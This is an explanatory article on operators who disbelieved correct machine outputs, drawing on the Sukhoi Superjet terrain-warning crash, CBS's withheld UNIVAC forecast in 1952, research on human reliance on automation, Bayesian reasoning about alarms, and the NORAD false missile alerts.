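# When operators suppressed correct machine predictions they found implausible

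## What counts as suppressing a correct machine output

Operators of automated systems sometimes decide that a correct warning, forecast or reading cannot be right, and switch it off, change it or keep it from those who need it. One example is the crash of a Sukhoi Superjet, a Russian regional airliner, on 9 May 2012. The crew were demonstrating the aircraft to potential customers south of Jakarta, with cloud hiding the mountains, when the terrain warning system sounded "Terrain ahead, pull up" and then, six times, "Avoid terrain". The captain switched the system off ten seconds after the first warning. His next recorded words were "may be ... data base", which investigators took to mean a fault in the system's stored map. The aircraft hit Mount Salak 38 seconds after the first warning, killing all 45 people aboard. According to the official Indonesian inquiry, the National Transportation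 Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), the aircraft had no malfunction, and simulator tests suggested that the crew could have escaped by reacting within 24 seconds of the first warning.

An output is any forecast, alarm, reading or recommendation from a machine that someone could act on. An override is a human decision to act against an output or not to act on it. An event counts as the suppression of a correct output when a person or organisation had the output in time to act but discounted, altered or withheld it, and the output was correct in the respect that mattered.

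The Superjet meets all of these conditions. The mountain was there, the captain still had about 14 seconds left when he reached for the switch, and he discounted the warning. Operators can also withhold an output, so that it may never reach the people it concerns, as when the people running the UNIVAC computer held back its early forecast on election night in 1952. Engineers can alter output in advance by writing a software rule that discards any reading outside the range they expect. The time requirement excludes a correct forecast that somebody finds in a file after the event.

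The definition does not imply blame. An operator can have good reasons to disbelieve a correct output. Whether those reasons were good is a question of probability that depends on how rare the event is and how often the machine errs.

### Disbelief and what people mistake for it

From outside, an operator who disbelieves an alarm looks much like one who never noticed it, misread the display, or believed it but decided that acting was not worthwhile, because in each case the alarm sounds and nobody does anything useful. The remedies differ, though. A louder alarm may reach an operator who has not noticed it, but it will probably only annoy one who has already decided that it is broken.

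During the Superjet flight, the approach controller in Jakarta failed to notice that the plane had vanished from his radar screen. He was handling 13 other aircraft, talking almost without pause, with no assistant or supervisor on duty. The committee's analysis puts the delay in noticing at about 24 minutes, although the clock times in its synopsis imply about 18. He missed the disappearance because his attention was elsewhere, not because he disbelieved the radar.

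It is harder to tell whether an operator ignored an output because they doubted it or because acting on it would be expensive. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and noted that other factors come between the two. Operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Operators can also believe an alarm without acting on it. For example, a plant manager may believe that a bearing is failing but gamble on running the pump to the end of the shift to avoid the cost of a shutdown. If the bearing then fails, the manager has a motive to claim honest doubt, so later testimony is weak evidence of whether the manager doubted the alarm.

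The captain of the Superjet also seems to have misread a display. About two minutes before the warnings, he showed his guest in the cockpit the terrain display while the aircraft was pointing north-east towards the Java Sea. It showed no high ground, and the guest remarked that it was flat. The committee thought this exchange could have persuaded the captain that the whole area was flat, although the display covered only what lay ahead. If so, misreading the correct display gave him a reason to disbelieve the correct warnings that followed.

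That explanation is an inference, as most accounts of an operator's state of mind must be. The direct evidence that the captain disbelieved the warning is a fragment of speech and the position of two buttons. Unfamiliarity with the equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the captain had been the lead test pilot when the Superjet's terrain and traffic warning system went through certification (Lacagnina, 2013, *Circle of Confusion*).

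### Four outcomes of a decision

An output is either correct or wrong, and the person who receives it either accepts it or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the output | Person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Corrective override |

Researchers also call a wrongful override "under-reliance" or a "detrimental override". They also call over-reliance "detrimental adherence" and correct acceptance "correct adherence".

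Accident files are a poor guide to how often each outcome occurs, because a corrective override usually prevents the trouble that would prompt an inquiry, while a wrongful override of a terrain warning can cause a crash that is then investigated. An experiment can count all four outcomes because the experimenters know the right answers in advance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from a language model, chosen so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

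Across 3,840 decisions, participants correctly accepted the advice in about 54% of cases and wrongly accepted it in about 15%. They overrode it in 30.5% of cases, with wrongful overrides making up 20.8 percentage points and corrective ones 9.7. Roughly two in three overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, about two thirds of their overrides were mistakes, slightly better than the three quarters expected from overriding at random. They ended with the right answer about 64% of the time, whereas accepting all the advice would have given 75%. The participants were not car dealers, and the researchers chose the 75% accuracy rate, so these results do not carry over to pilots or control rooms.

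How often people override a machine is a poor measure of how well they do it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and gets two in three right, and a person overrides one answer in three. The final decisions are 100% correct if the person overrides only wrong answers, but 33.3% correct if the person overrides only right ones.

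### Hits, misses and false alarms

Alarms have a vocabulary of their own, which describes the machine before any person has responded. A hit is an alarm raised when the condition it reports is present. A miss is silence when the condition is present, and a false alarm is an alarm when it is absent. (Silence when nothing is wrong completes the set; engineers call it a correct rejection.)

The Superjet's own warning system correctly detected the danger from Mount Salak. The radar software in Jakarta, which was supposed to alert controllers when an aircraft flew dangerously low, gave no warning. Lacagnina reports that nobody had entered the terrain around the mountain into the software.

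Most alarms compare a measurement with a threshold. An alarm on a pump bearing, for example, might sound above a set temperature. Healthy bearings sometimes run hot and failing ones sometimes run cool, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The following figures are invented, but the pattern is general. With the threshold at 80°C, the alarm sounds for 95 of every 100 failing bearings and 10 of every 100 healthy ones. Raising the threshold to 90°C cuts false alarms to 1 in every 100 healthy bearings, but the alarm then misses 30 of every 100 failing ones instead of 5.

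Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the designer has to distinguish failing bearings from healthy ones more accurately, for example by measuring vibration as well as heat. Designers of safety equipment usually prefer a low threshold, since a miss may kill someone and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. The people who answer the alarms then have to respond to more false ones, which affects how they treat the next alarm.

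A correct warning protects people only if someone acts on it, so when an operator wrongly overrides one, the result is the same as if the machine had given no warning.

### Misuse and disuse

The modern terms for these failures come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or under-use of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people left operating the system. Abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse.

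Parasuraman and Riley attributed disuse of automation largely to false alarms, which they traced to designers who had often set the threshold without considering how rare the condition was. By this account, much of what looks like stubbornness in operators begins with an engineer's decision years earlier. But this does not explain why the Superjet's captain blamed the database, because the committee's account of the flight's last minutes includes no run of earlier false warnings.

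Lee and See illustrated misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrated disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

The paper mills show that disuse covers more than wrongful override. An operator who never turns a system on neglects it without overriding any output, and one who generally relies on a system can still reject the one warning that mattered. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) divides the causes into two kinds. Some operators do not realise they can choose between the machine and manual control. Others see the choice but misjudge what each option is worth, and disbelief in an output belongs to this second kind.

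More recent writers have mostly replaced the 1997 terms. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) equate disuse with under-reliance and misuse with over-reliance. They treat over-reliance as a behavior, regardless of how the person feels about the machine.

### Appropriate reliance

The goal is usually called appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. It has to be judged case by case, because a person can accept exactly as many outputs as the machine gets right and still reject some correct ones.

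Researchers agree more on the idea than on how to measure it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) described the term as poorly defined in the literature. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches still in use.

Ten of the experiments took what the reviewers call the traditional view, which compares only the final decision with the truth. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, in which people decide first, then see the machine's advice and can change their minds. This view counts only the cases where person and machine initially disagreed, on the grounds that someone who already held the machine's answer has not relied on it. The remaining two took a "dominance" view and assessed whether the machine's influence on the person did good or harm.

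When a person starts with a wrong answer, sees correct advice, and keeps the wrong answer, the traditional view calls this under-reliance, the appropriateness view calls it "incorrect self-reliance", and the dominance view calls it "detrimental self-reliance". All three terms describe a wrongful override. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the appropriateness labels. They fit the historical cases fairly well, because operators disbelieve an output when it contradicts something they already expected, as the captain expected flat ground.

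The choice of method affects what the numbers mean. Mishra and colleagues showed the advice alongside the listing from the start, so some of their "correct adherence" must come from people who would have given the same answer unaided. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reported under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%. These rates can't be compared directly, because under-reliance was calculated as a share of the opportunities for the AI to help, and over-reliance as a share of the times the humans had been right at first.

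*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends examining responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, and the used-car experiment shows why. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%), but mostly because its members agreed with the model more often, which raises accuracy when the model is usually right. They accepted more of its correct advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and caught fewer of its errors (35.4% against 43.8%), though the difference in errors caught could be due to chance.

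### Outputs that are partly correct

Many outputs are partly right and partly wrong, but all these counts treat each one as either right or wrong. An election forecast can predict the right winner and get the margin badly wrong. A leak alarm can correctly detect a leak but give the wrong location, and a crew that finds dry ground there then has what looks like solid evidence that the alarm was false. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about language models, whose long answers can be correct in one sentence and mistaken in the next.

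The workable test is whether the output was correct about what the decision depended on. A terrain warning that misjudged the distance to a mountain by a few hundred metres would still have been a correct reason to climb. A forecast that gets only the winner right is correct for someone deciding whether to announce a winner, but of little use to someone who has bet on the margin. The test leaves room for argument, particularly when several people needed the same output for different purposes.

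Raees and Papangelis describe work on AI systems that give a correct prediction with a wrong explanation. An operator who rejects the prediction after spotting the flaw in the explanation has still made a wrongful override, even though they reasoned with some care.

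## Election night 1952: the UNIVAC forecast that was held back

On 4 November 1952 the American television network CBS used a computer to forecast a presidential election from the first votes counted. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican and wartime general, was running against Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic governor of Illinois. The computer, a UNIVAC, had more than 5,000 vacuum tubes and stored data as sound waves in tanks of mercury (WRVO, 2012). Its manufacturer, Remington Rand, ran it at a factory in Philadelphia while CBS broadcast from New York. Early in the evening it correctly forecast an Eisenhower landslide, but the people running it thought this could not be right, so they kept the forecast off the air and altered the program.

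Newspapers, textbooks and museums have retold this story for decades, usually as one about a machine that outsmarted people. The fullest check of it against the record is *Battle of the Brains* (Chinoy, 2010), a dissertation by a former newspaper reporter who tracked down the complete CBS and NBC television broadcasts. A book followed in 2024, and a review of it, *Predicting the Winner* (Parry, 2024), counts 25 archives and 13 hours of footage among its sources. This research supports the outline of the popular story, but the popular account of who made the decision, when they made it and what everyone else knew at the time is much less reliable.

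### How the program worked

Arthur Draper, a Remington Rand executive, later wrote that the company's engineers had "very blithely assumed" the calculation was possible, and then found that nobody had even a vague formula for it. On 7 October they brought in Max Woodbury, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, expecting to need him for a few days. By the end of the month Woodbury had eight people working 60-hour weeks on mechanical calculators. He finished the formulas eight days before the election, and the programmers each worked 90 to 120 hours in the last week.

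Early returns can mislead because the places that count first are not typical of the country. A city may report before the farms around it, and eastern states report before western ones. The program therefore compared each place with its own past. CBS supplied hourly records of the 1944 and 1948 counts in each state, including each candidate's votes and the percentage of precincts that had reported. The program also used state results going back to 1928. From these it calculated an expected vote for each state, then measured the swing, which is the difference between the incoming vote and the expected one.

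In a simplified example with invented figures, past voting suggests that the Republican should have 45% of a state's vote when a tenth of its precincts have reported, but he has 53%, a swing of 8 points. If other states that are counting show a similar swing, the program adds about 8 points to the Republican's expected vote in a state where the polls are still open. A state that past voting would give to the Democrat by 56 to 44 then becomes a narrow Republican win. Sidney Alexander, an economic adviser at CBS, got the credit for this last step, which let the program make a national forecast before much of the country had counted any votes.

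In states that had begun to count, the program combined the expected vote with the actual vote, giving the actual vote more weight as the night went on. In eight states whose big cities voted very differently from the countryside, it calculated the city and rural votes separately. It then added up the states to forecast the electoral vote, which decides the presidency. Each state had a fixed number of electoral votes, and a candidate needed 266 to win. The program also estimated the probability that its forecast was correct and printed this as odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%, and odds of 100 to 1 mean about 99%.

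Because the team expected bad data, operators typed each set of returns three times, and the three versions had to match. The program rejected a count if it included more precincts than the area had, if the votes per precinct fell outside the usual range, or if the total was lower than one reported earlier. These checks could catch typing errors and absurd figures, but not wrong figures that looked ordinary.

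The program was most vulnerable to error when estimating states with no returns. If the early states had swung towards Eisenhower for reasons particular to them, the program would wrongly apply the same swing to every uncounted state. Unless the equations allowed for this, the program would also overstate the certainty of the result. So it would forecast a landslide at very long odds if one was coming, but it might also do so if the swing calculation had gone wrong.

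### The forecasts in order

The forecast that never went on air was based on 3,398,745 votes. The line above the figures on the printout read "It's awfully early, but I'll go out on a limb." The forecast gave Eisenhower 43 of the 48 states and 438 electoral votes to Stevenson's 93. Some surviving copies show the odds as "00 to 1" because the programmers had never expected to need three digits, according to the Computer History Museum's *UNIVAC predicts the election results*.

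Meanwhile CBS had been promising its viewers a forecast. At about 8:20 Charles Collingwood, the reporter assigned to UNIVAC, sat in New York at a dummy control panel with bulbs wired to Christmas tree flashers and asked the computer for its prediction, but none came. Shortly before 9:30 he told viewers that the prediction was not ready. The first forecast, a comfortable Eisenhower win of 314 electoral votes to 217, aired at about 10:30.

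An hour later, Collingwood read out UNIVAC's next forecast, which split the states evenly, gave Stevenson more of the popular vote and left Eisenhower ahead by only nine electoral votes. Somebody off camera could be heard saying "Aw, come on!" as he read it. By then nearly all the news from the count was good for Eisenhower. Within about a quarter of an hour, UNIVAC's odds on an Eisenhower win were back at 100 to 1.

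| Forecast | Electoral votes, Eisenhower–Stevenson | States | Popular vote, millions | Odds on Eisenhower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never aired | 438–93 | 43–5 | about 33–19 | 100 to 1 or better |
| Aired about 10:30 | 314–217 | 28–20 | 27.4–24.5 | 3 to 1 |
| Aired about 11:30 | 270–261 | 24–24 | 25–26 | 8 to 7 |
| Aired about 11:45 | 424–107 | 40–8 | 29–23 | over 100 to 1 |
| Result | 442–89 | 39–9 | about 34–27 | |

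Just before 12:30 Collingwood asked Draper, live from Philadelphia, what had gone wrong. Draper said that the troubles had all been human. He described the first forecast and said, "We just plain didn't believe it." The team had told the program to disregard much of its information about the trend, on the assumption that this information was wrong. He concluded that "we should have had nerve enough to believe the machine in the first place", and promised to believe it next time. (Believing it every time would have been a poor policy too, since election-night computing was still having shaky episodes when the 21st century began.)

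### Why the team did not believe it

In a report written soon after the election, Woodbury and Herbert Mitchell, the head of Remington Rand's UNIVAC applications department, explained why they had decided that releasing the forecast was too risky. The programmers were exhausted and had not had time to test the whole procedure on data from an earlier election. Herman Lukoff, the engineer responsible for keeping the machine running, remembered the officials conferring and saying, "We can't let this go out. The risk is too great."

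Draper's later account focused more on the forecast itself, which was based on a small fraction of the vote. Many states had reported nothing, and the forecast gave Eisenhower several Southern states on almost no returns, even though the South had voted Democratic for generations. Draper found it "beyond comprehension" that UNIVAC could produce such a certain forecast from so little data. Phil Vincent, another official in the room, said in a speech a few years later that some of them had trusted the Gallup poll more than UNIVAC's extrapolation.

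The team's best reason for doubt was that the program had never been tested on an election with a known result. Fatigue also made an unnoticed programming mistake more likely, and an error in the swing calculation would have shown up in the Southern states, which the program had called from only a handful of votes.

The polls were a weaker reason. In 1948 the pollsters had wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat President Truman, so in 1952 they were cautious. Gallup's final poll had Eisenhower ahead by 47% to 40%, with 13% undecided, and allowed for a 50–50 split. Newspapers in different states ran the same report of it under headlines favouring different candidates. Such a poll shows that the pollster is unsure, not that the election will be close. Eight days before the vote, Samuel Lubell, an analyst who had spent four months interviewing voters, had described how Eisenhower could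 plausibly win by a landslide. The memory of 1948 therefore influenced the Philadelphia team at least partly by making the polls vaguer.

Remington Rand also had a business to protect. Chinoy told an interviewer for Next Avenue's *Predicting Who Will Be President* that the team feared a mistake would set their project back for years. This fear makes it harder to tell what they believed, because they might have held back even a forecast they thought was probably right. Lukoff's recollection fits that kind of caution. But Draper said on the night itself that they had not believed the forecast, and Vincent remembered them deciding that the machine "could not possibly be right", so disbelief was certainly part of the reason they held it back.

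### What changing the program did

The team looked for programming errors and found none. They then weakened the part of the program that applied the swing to places with no returns. This pulled the forecast for those places back towards their past voting, which was bound to help Stevenson because the Democrats had won the last five presidential elections.

The weakening of the program explains the 10:30 forecast fairly well. The 11:30 forecast is harder to explain, because Eisenhower's position in the count had improved by then, and even a weakened program's forecast should have shifted toward him as real votes replaced estimates. Sig Mickelson, who ran news and public affairs at CBS television, later blamed the near-tie partly on an extra zero in Stevenson's New York total. If so, a typing error caused part of what Draper attributed to lack of nerve. But the limit on votes per precinct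 should have caught a mistake of that size.

The participants also disagree on the sequence. Lukoff remembered that a first change still gave overwhelming results and a second produced the 8 to 7 odds. He put the broadcast of those odds at 9:15, more than two hours before they appear in the footage. Woodbury and Mitchell wrote that the near-tie was the first forecast sent to CBS for broadcast. On air, Draper conflated the 10:30 and 11:30 forecasts. Chinoy could not fully reconcile these accounts with one another or with the recordings.

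### Who held it back

In many versions of the story, the people who disbelieved the forecast are at CBS. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 4th* says that the newscasters Walter Cronkite and Collingwood postponed the announcement. It also says, wrongly, that the polls had predicted a Stevenson landslide. Vice says that Mickelson ordered the result thrown out. Even Library Journal's review of Chinoy's own book, *Predicting the Winner*, attributes the disbelief to CBS staff.

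The people who were in the Philadelphia factory gave a different account. Lukoff named Mitchell, Woodbury, Draper and Vincent as the officials who conferred, and no one on the team suggested that these officials informed CBS. Mickelson wrote in 1972 that the network's news executives had not known a forecast existed, and in 1989 he also placed the decision in Philadelphia. A 1999 news article attributed the decision to Mickelson but gave no source.

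The footage is consistent with the Philadelphia version. Collingwood seemed surprised and then frustrated at having nothing to report. Once the returns were running strongly for Eisenhower, a network that knew of a landslide forecast would have had every reason to air it. In a radio script the next day, Collingwood blamed the "miserable statisticians" in charge of the machine. But Chinoy found no document that settles whether CBS took part in the decision. Bochannek (2012) also left the question open in *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*. Shih, in *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting*, an article about the 2024 book, says the UNIVAC team delayed sending the forecast to CBS.

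### When it was made

The unaired forecast was probably made at 9:15 or a little later. Most accounts say 8:30, which would place it well ahead of the human commentators. But the forecast used 3.4 million votes, and the team got its returns by teletype from CBS, whose broadcast total was only about 1.2 million at 8:30 and 2.4 million at 9:00. The total passed 3 million a few minutes before 9:15 and reached 4.1 million by about 9:20. Operators also had to type in the figures, and the program took five minutes to run. IEEE-USA InSight gives about 9:15 as Chinoy's estimate.

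The surviving documents conflict on the time of the forecast. The computer did not time-stamp the printouts, though some have "8:30 PM" written on them in different hands. Woodbury and Mitchell's report exists in two nearly identical versions, one giving 8:30 and the other 9:15. An early edition of the *Baltimore Sun* put the national count at about 3.4 million votes at 9:00, so the total on screen may have lagged behind the news agencies. Even that lag would not put the forecast as early as 8:30.

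One news agency reported that the 314–217 forecast was based on 3,398,745 votes. The reporter may have mixed up two printouts. Or the team may have rerun the same returns after changing the program, in which case the forecast viewers saw at 10:30 used votes more than an hour old.

Later accounts have also understated the share of the vote counted. MIT Technology Review's *Picking the President* (2004) put it at 1%, but the 3.4 million votes counted were about 5.5% of the more than 61 million eventually cast.

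### What reporters could already see

The later time matters because the evidence for Eisenhower was building quickly. The *Hartford Courant* had called Connecticut for him at 7:40. By 8:15 Cronkite was remarking on CBS television that Eisenhower led in South Carolina. At 8:35, after checking that UNIVAC had not yet reported, Lubell told CBS radio listeners that Eisenhower would break the Democratic hold on the South. "I'm ahead of UNIVAC," he said. At about 9:05 a *New York Times* reporter saw the result from Rome, an industrial city in New York state, and told an editor that the election looked decided.

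Some of this evidence comes from articles written after the result, when it was easy to remember having expected it. The recordings are more reliable, and the evidence in them is more mixed. Shortly before 9:30 CBS showed Stevenson ahead in electoral votes, 195 to 188, with no explanation for the change. H. V. Kaltenborn, NBC's senior commentator, began the evening by saying the popular vote would be close. By 8:50 he conceded there was a "glimmering" of a landslide, and at 9:35 he predicted an Eisenhower victory.

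The journalists had seen which way the election was going by the time UNIVAC produced its forecast, and in some cases earlier, but few were ready to say how large the win would be. If CBS had aired the forecast at 9:20, viewers would have had an electoral count within four votes of the final one while the network's own commentators were still talking about trends.

### How right the forecast was

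The forecast was off by only four electoral votes out of 531, but it was less accurate on the popular vote. It put the two candidates' combined total at about 52 million votes, and they received about 61 million. It underestimated Eisenhower's vote by about a million and Stevenson's by about 8 million, so it gave Eisenhower 63% of the two-party vote instead of the 55% he won.

A forecast can miss the popular vote by this much and still be close on the electoral vote, because a candidate gets all of a state's electoral votes whether the margin there is one point or thirty. Eisenhower's 55% was already enough to win 39 states, so overstating his share could not change the electoral count much.

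Errors in individual states also cancelled out. The forecast gave Stevenson five states worth 93 electoral votes, but he won nine states worth 89. He must have lost at least one of the five, because together they were worth more than his actual total. At least five of the nine states he won had therefore been forecast for Eisenhower, so the forecast was wrong in at least six of the 48 states.

Massachusetts may have been one of them. Remington Rand later discovered that the Massachusetts counts fed to UNIVAC had been wrong all night, despite the checks. After midnight, the computer still predicted that Stevenson would win the state, although a third of the vote was in and three Massachusetts newspapers had called it for Eisenhower. The team had correctly suspected a fault in the system, but the fault did not overturn the national forecast.

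The forecast that went out at about 11:45 missed the electoral vote by 18, but it gave Eisenhower 56% of the two-party vote, almost exactly what he got. It was much better on the popular vote than the forecast held back earlier, although it was based on far more votes. One election cannot show whether odds of 100 to 1 were right, because a candidate with 3 to 1 odds in his favor would also usually win.

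CBS wanted to tell its audience who was winning and whether the race would be close. The unaired forecast was right about both, so for CBS's purposes, holding it back was a wrongful override. But its popular-vote figures would have misled anyone who relied on them.

### NBC's Monrobot

NBC also had a computer that night, the Monrobot, a desk-sized machine made by the Monroe Calculating Machine Company that stood in the New York studio. It had been damaged on arrival, when bits of solder fell onto its magnetic drum memory, and one of its engineers spent hours picking them out. Its forecasting method is unknown.

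The Monrobot's first result went out at about 10:05, before any from UNIVAC, and gave odds of 6 to 5 on Eisenhower. The odds rose to 3 to 1 around midnight and 10 to 1 after 1 a.m. Morgan Beatty, the reporter presenting it, tossed the last printout aside and said they might as well make it 100 to 1. Nobody at NBC seems to have doubted the machine, and they had little reason to. Its first odds amounted to a probability of about 55%, and Kaltenborn had predicted an Eisenhower win half an hour earlier.

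Beatty also claimed that the Monrobot had pointed to Eisenhower well before NBC put it on the air. The delay resembles the one at CBS, but there is no sign that doubt caused it. The producers may have scheduled the computer for the second hour of the television broadcast, or the damage may have slowed it.

Neither network was pleased at first. An NBC executive wrote privately of the Monrobot's "baleful influence" on Beatty and called the CBS UNIVAC "a real embarrassment". NBC used no computer for the 1954 elections, but CBS used UNIVAC again in 1954 and 1956. Draper called election night one of the worst nights of his life, but his admission gave Remington Rand a far better story than the broadcast had. The Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024), a report of a talk by Chinoy, says the company's publicity campaign drove the retelling of the story.

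### The check that nobody made

Chinoy concludes that the team compared the landslide forecast with their own expectation of a close race and neglected to compare it with the news, although they could have turned on a radio, watched the CBS broadcast or asked experienced political reporters what they were hearing. They could have found out this way whether Eisenhower was doing unexpectedly well in Connecticut and South Carolina, even if checking the calculations in real time was impossible, as Draper maintained.

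Such news would have been an imperfect check, because UNIVAC and the broadcasters both depended largely on vote counts from the news agencies, and a mistake in those counts could have misled both. But a reporter comparing a town's complete result with its 1948 vote was not using Woodbury's equations, so the comparison could have helped the team check for a fault in the swing calculation, which was what it feared most. Chinoy found no clear evidence of any arrangement for the team to discuss a forecast with CBS journalists before deciding what to do with it. CBS had sent a camera crew to the Philadelphia factory that night, but no correspondent.

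## How much an operator should believe a surprising output

The UNIVAC team had doubted its forecast for two main reasons: a landslide seemed unlikely, and nobody had tested the program on an earlier election. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine the two considerations. Written with odds, it is a single multiplication:

odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio

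The odds before the output express the event's prior probability. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the machine gives this output when the event is real than when it is not. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4.

### One alarm

Suppose a pipeline has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in any hour. Its detector catches 95% of leaks and gives a false alarm in 1% of hours without a leak. These figures are invented, and real pipeline alarms are messier. Before an alarm, the odds of a leak are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. The odds become 95 to 9,999, so the probability of a leak is about 0.9%.

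In a million hours there are about 100 with a leak, and the detector sounds in 95 of them. It also sounds in 1% of the 999,900 hours without a leak, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real. This share is the alarm's positive predictive value. It is much lower than many people expect from a detector that is right so often, because leaks are so rare.

An operator who hears this alarm is right to think it is probably false, but a leak is now 94 times as likely as it was a minute earlier.

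The prior probability also depends on what else the operator knows. If a contractor is digging beside the pipe and the chance of a leak that hour is 1 in 100, the probability of a leak after the same alarm is 49%. An operator who always uses the long-run average will therefore underrate alarms that sound when there is already some reason to suspect a leak.

A forecast needs different treatment from an alarm because it may already include a prior. UNIVAC's program started from past voting in each state, so anyone who marked down its forecast because the South had always voted Democratic was partly counting the same evidence twice. The odds the program printed did not help operators judge the forecast's reliability, because they came from the same untested equations.

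### A second alarm

Suppose a second detector, working on a different principle, also sounds. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, the operator can multiply the odds by 95 again. The odds become 9,025 to 9,999, a probability of about 47%. A third independent alarm would raise the probability to about 99%.

A repeat alarm from the same sensor is far weaker evidence. If a damaged wire caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another. If the sensor sounds again 95% of the time when there is a leak and 90% of the time when its first alarm was false, the likelihood ratio for the repeat is 95/90, or about 1.06, and the probability of a leak stays at about 1%. An operator who treated the repeat as independent would put it at 47%.

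Silence from the independent detector is also evidence against a leak. The detector stays silent in 5% of leaks and 99% of leak-free hours, so its silence divides the odds of a leak by about 20. This holds only if the detector is working and would have had time to detect one.

| What the operator has seen | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| No information from any detector | 0.01% |
| One alarm | 0.94% |
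| One alarm, repeated by the same sensor | 0.99% |
| One alarm, and an alarm from an independent detector | 47% |
| One alarm, and silence from an independent detector | 0.05% |

### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

Whether to shut the pipeline down depends on the cost of each possible mistake as well as the probability of a leak. If a needless shutdown costs C, ignoring a real leak costs L, and the probability of a leak is p, then ignoring the alarm costs pL on average and shutting down costs (1 − p)C. Shutting down is cheaper when p is greater than C/(C + L).

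If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. After the first alarm, the probability of a leak is 0.94%, so the operator should shut down even though the alarm is almost certainly false. Over many alarms, this policy causes about 105 needless shutdowns for each leak it catches. Together they cost about 105C, while the leak would have cost 1,000C. The calculation assumes that the hundredth needless shutdown costs no more than the first and that the staff still respond to the alarm by then.

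Checking first can be better still. With the same figures, ignoring an alarm costs 9.4C on average and shutting down at once costs 0.99C. If the operator consults the independent detector and shuts down only when it agrees, the average cost falls to 0.48C, nearly all of it from leaks that detector misses. Checking stops being worthwhile if the delay adds more than about 6% of L to the damage from a real leak.

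The threshold can also be high. Remington Rand, with its computer business at stake, may have seen less harm in saying nothing than in a wrong forecast. If so, C was larger than L, and the company could sensibly hold back a forecast it thought was probably right. CBS and its viewers faced different harms, so for them the same probability could have justified a broadcast.

### The North American missile warnings

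Between November 1979 and June 1980, American officers received several computer warnings of a Soviet missile attack and correctly disbelieved them. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, analysed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers.

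The designers had provided an independent check. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself, so a natural event that caused a false detection in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. The satellites and the newest submarine-missile radars also sent their data directly to all four command posts, as the senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). An officer outside NORAD could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the sensors' own reports.

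On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario got into the live system, and NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed things that could not have been present in a real mass attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. The officers judged the warning false in under six minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

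The next warnings came from a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took any action. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the same display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. It cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Some minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and later it showed 220 land-based ones that had supposedly all landed already.

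NORAD's messages fed the displays at both command posts, so missiles appearing on both screens were closer to one warning shown twice than to two independent warnings. The differences between the displays were more informative, because a real attack should have looked much the same from Nebraska and from Washington. Hart and Goldwater concluded from interviews with Air Force staff that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The officers had noticed that the sensors had detected nothing, that the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and that the displays differed between command posts.

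Strategic Air Command nevertheless ordered its crews to their bombers and had them start the engines within about two minutes of the first warning on 3 June. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown explained to Carter that the command took this step even when it knew the data were ambiguous, to make sure the bombers could survive an attack. He also wrote that the duty officers had realised from the start that the warning was probably false.

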